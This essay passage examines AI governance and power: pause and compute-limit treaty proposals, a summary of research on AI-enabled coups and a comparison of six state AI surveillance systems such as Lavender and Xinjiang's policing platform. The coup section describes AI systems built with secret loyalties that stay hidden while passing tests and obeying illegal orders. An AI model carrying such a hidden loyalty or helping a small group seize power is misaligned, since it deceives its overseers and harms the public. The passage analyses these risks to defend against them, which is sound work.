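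Brennan underestimates the alternatives to force. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in them with countries that refused to join. A similar rule might work quite well for AI, because a handful of companies make nearly all the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. It would work less well against a large country with its own chip industry, so governments would still have to decide whether to use force in that case.

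The proposals of 2025 mostly focused on regulating machines. In November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of clusters larger than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen of those chips cost roughly half a million dollars, so the monitoring would affect few private individuals and be far narrower than giving everyone a freedom tag.

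But the draft would also ban some research, including work on training powerful AI with less computing, because such work could make the limits useless. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, after three years one chip could do what had once taken 27, and a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one to have the same effect. Inspectors who had started with large data centres would need to know what was happening in ordinary offices, and a government would decide which algorithms scientists could publish.

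In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The second condition gives the public a say in ending the ban, although the statement does not specify who would measure that support.

These proposals are not authoritarian in the sense of preventing voters from removing a government. Nuclear inspectors already visit reactors in democracies, and parliaments can ratify a treaty, let courts review it and withdraw from it later. Howard Scott's followers waited for a collapse that would end elections, whereas most campaigners for a pause in AI development are asking elected governments to prevent a collapse. A government could still misuse a pause by banning its critics as a threat to human survival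 or, as Lenin did with labour discipline, by never setting an end date for the emergency.

### Fewer people to disobey

In March 1920 rebellious troops occupied Berlin and installed a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. Workers went on strike, senior civil servants ignored his orders and the central bank refused to give him money. Kapp could not govern without their cooperation, and he fled within days.

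People who seize power have always needed others to fight, watch, calculate and keep the government running, and those people could refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work instead, so a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

A coup could be much more likely to succeed if it needs fewer people to obey. If each commander independently has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is about 12 per cent with 20 commanders and 73 per cent with three. Real commanders watch one another, so one refusal may lead to several more, or a show of confidence may bring everyone into line. But a smaller group also has fewer people who might start a refusal.

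Davidson and his co-authors identify three main risk factors. AI systems might be loyal to the head of an institution instead of to its rules, so that an army of machines would obey a president's illegal orders. Someone might also build in a secret loyalty that stayed hidden while the system passed its tests and worked normally for the government. Finally, a small group might have exclusive access to AI abilities useful in a coup, such as planning, persuasion or hacking. A leading AI company could gain this advantage simply by using its best model for months before anyone else had an equivalent.

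They recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, protect them from tampering and let independent auditors check them for secret loyalties. Governments, they argue, should require military AI to follow the law rather than one person, and buy it from several suppliers so that no single system controls most of the country's military force. They also want legislatures, courts and other bodies to have access to advanced AI, so that the executive does not outmatch them.

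Some of these remedies conflict with what governments want. A model that refuses to help with a coup has to judge some orders for itself. The D.C. Circuit has treated Anthropic's trained refusals as a possible security risk, and an army would reasonably fear that its model might mistake a lawful operation for a coup. Congress could reduce the conflict by deciding in advance which orders a model must refuse.

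Giving many people access to the most capable AI makes it harder for a small group to dominate, but it also makes it easier for an individual to make a dangerous weapon, which is Bostrom's worry. Restricting access does the reverse. Giving a legislature its own secure access, without letting the public download the model, would avoid part of the problem, though the legislature would still have to trust whoever ran the computers.

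The argument that AI could make rulers less dependent on people assumes that it will become much better at work that now needs them, especially physical work. Until machines can guard prisons, a ruler will need human guards, who might let prisoners out. Data centres also need electricity, repairs and spare parts, which workers can withhold. The danger would probably grow in stages, as AI became able to replace analysts and clerks before soldiers and electricians. In James Scott's theory, disastrous plans require a state able and willing to force people to comply, and AI would let such a state do so with fewer officials.

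This mechanism does not depend on anyone's ideology. A president who had never heard of longtermism, or who opposed all AI safety research, could benefit from it.

### Surveillance systems in six countries

Governments have already used AI to watch and control people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, June 2026) compares six systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. It draws on investigative reports, audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and official statements, gathered mostly in July and August 2025. The paper traces each system through ten stages, from the original idea to testing, oversight and current use, to identify features that supported authoritarian practices, such as monitoring people to prevent dissent and keeping safeguards that did not really restrain anyone.

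| System | Place | Purpose | Problem identified | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading licence plates | Police give vague reasons for searches, so audits achieve little | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Officers have wide discretion and procedures vary | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often | Dismantled |
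| Lavender | Gaza | Identifying military targets for Israel | A reported 10 per cent error rate and checks of about 20 seconds | Reportedly out of use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Policing | It targets Uyghurs and combines medical, location and other data | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow | Metro payments by face | Police used it to detain protesters | Expanding |

Sania and colleagues found similar features everywhere, though in different combinations. They had expected the features to differ greatly between democracies and dictatorships. Central control helped the authorities in Xinjiang and Moscow combine data and avoid scrutiny. Control of the American camera network, by contrast, was split among police, businesses, homeowners' associations and Flock Safety, so nobody was clearly responsible for abuses, and informal sharing gave federal agencies a way around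 state laws.

The similarity is partly a result of the method. Sania and colleagues chose systems for surveillance or control, looked for features that enable authoritarian practices, and left the features that limit such practices for later research. They also did not try to compare how much harm the systems did. A vague entry in an American search log and the mass detention of Uyghurs may both involve poor oversight, but they are very different events. The researchers warn against generalising widely from only six cases.

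Formal democracy is also a poor guide to some of these cases. Israel holds competitive elections, but the people in Gaza whom its army's Lavender system marked as targets could not vote in them. The army says analysts checked each target against international law and its own rules. According to investigative reports, the checks often consisted of confirming that the target was male.

The study gives good evidence that AI can support repression without an advanced model or a special ideology, such as belief in superintelligence or space colonisation. Officials mostly justified the systems as ways to fight crime, and presented Sfera as a convenient way for passengers to pay. In Xinjiang, sophisticated cameras collected the data, but simple rules determined who was detained.

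Amsterdam's officials dropped SlimmeCheck after a pilot showed that it performed worse than the existing method. They had allowed outsiders to examine it and published the test results. The American cameras and British vans also operate under governments that voters can remove, but their use is still spreading.
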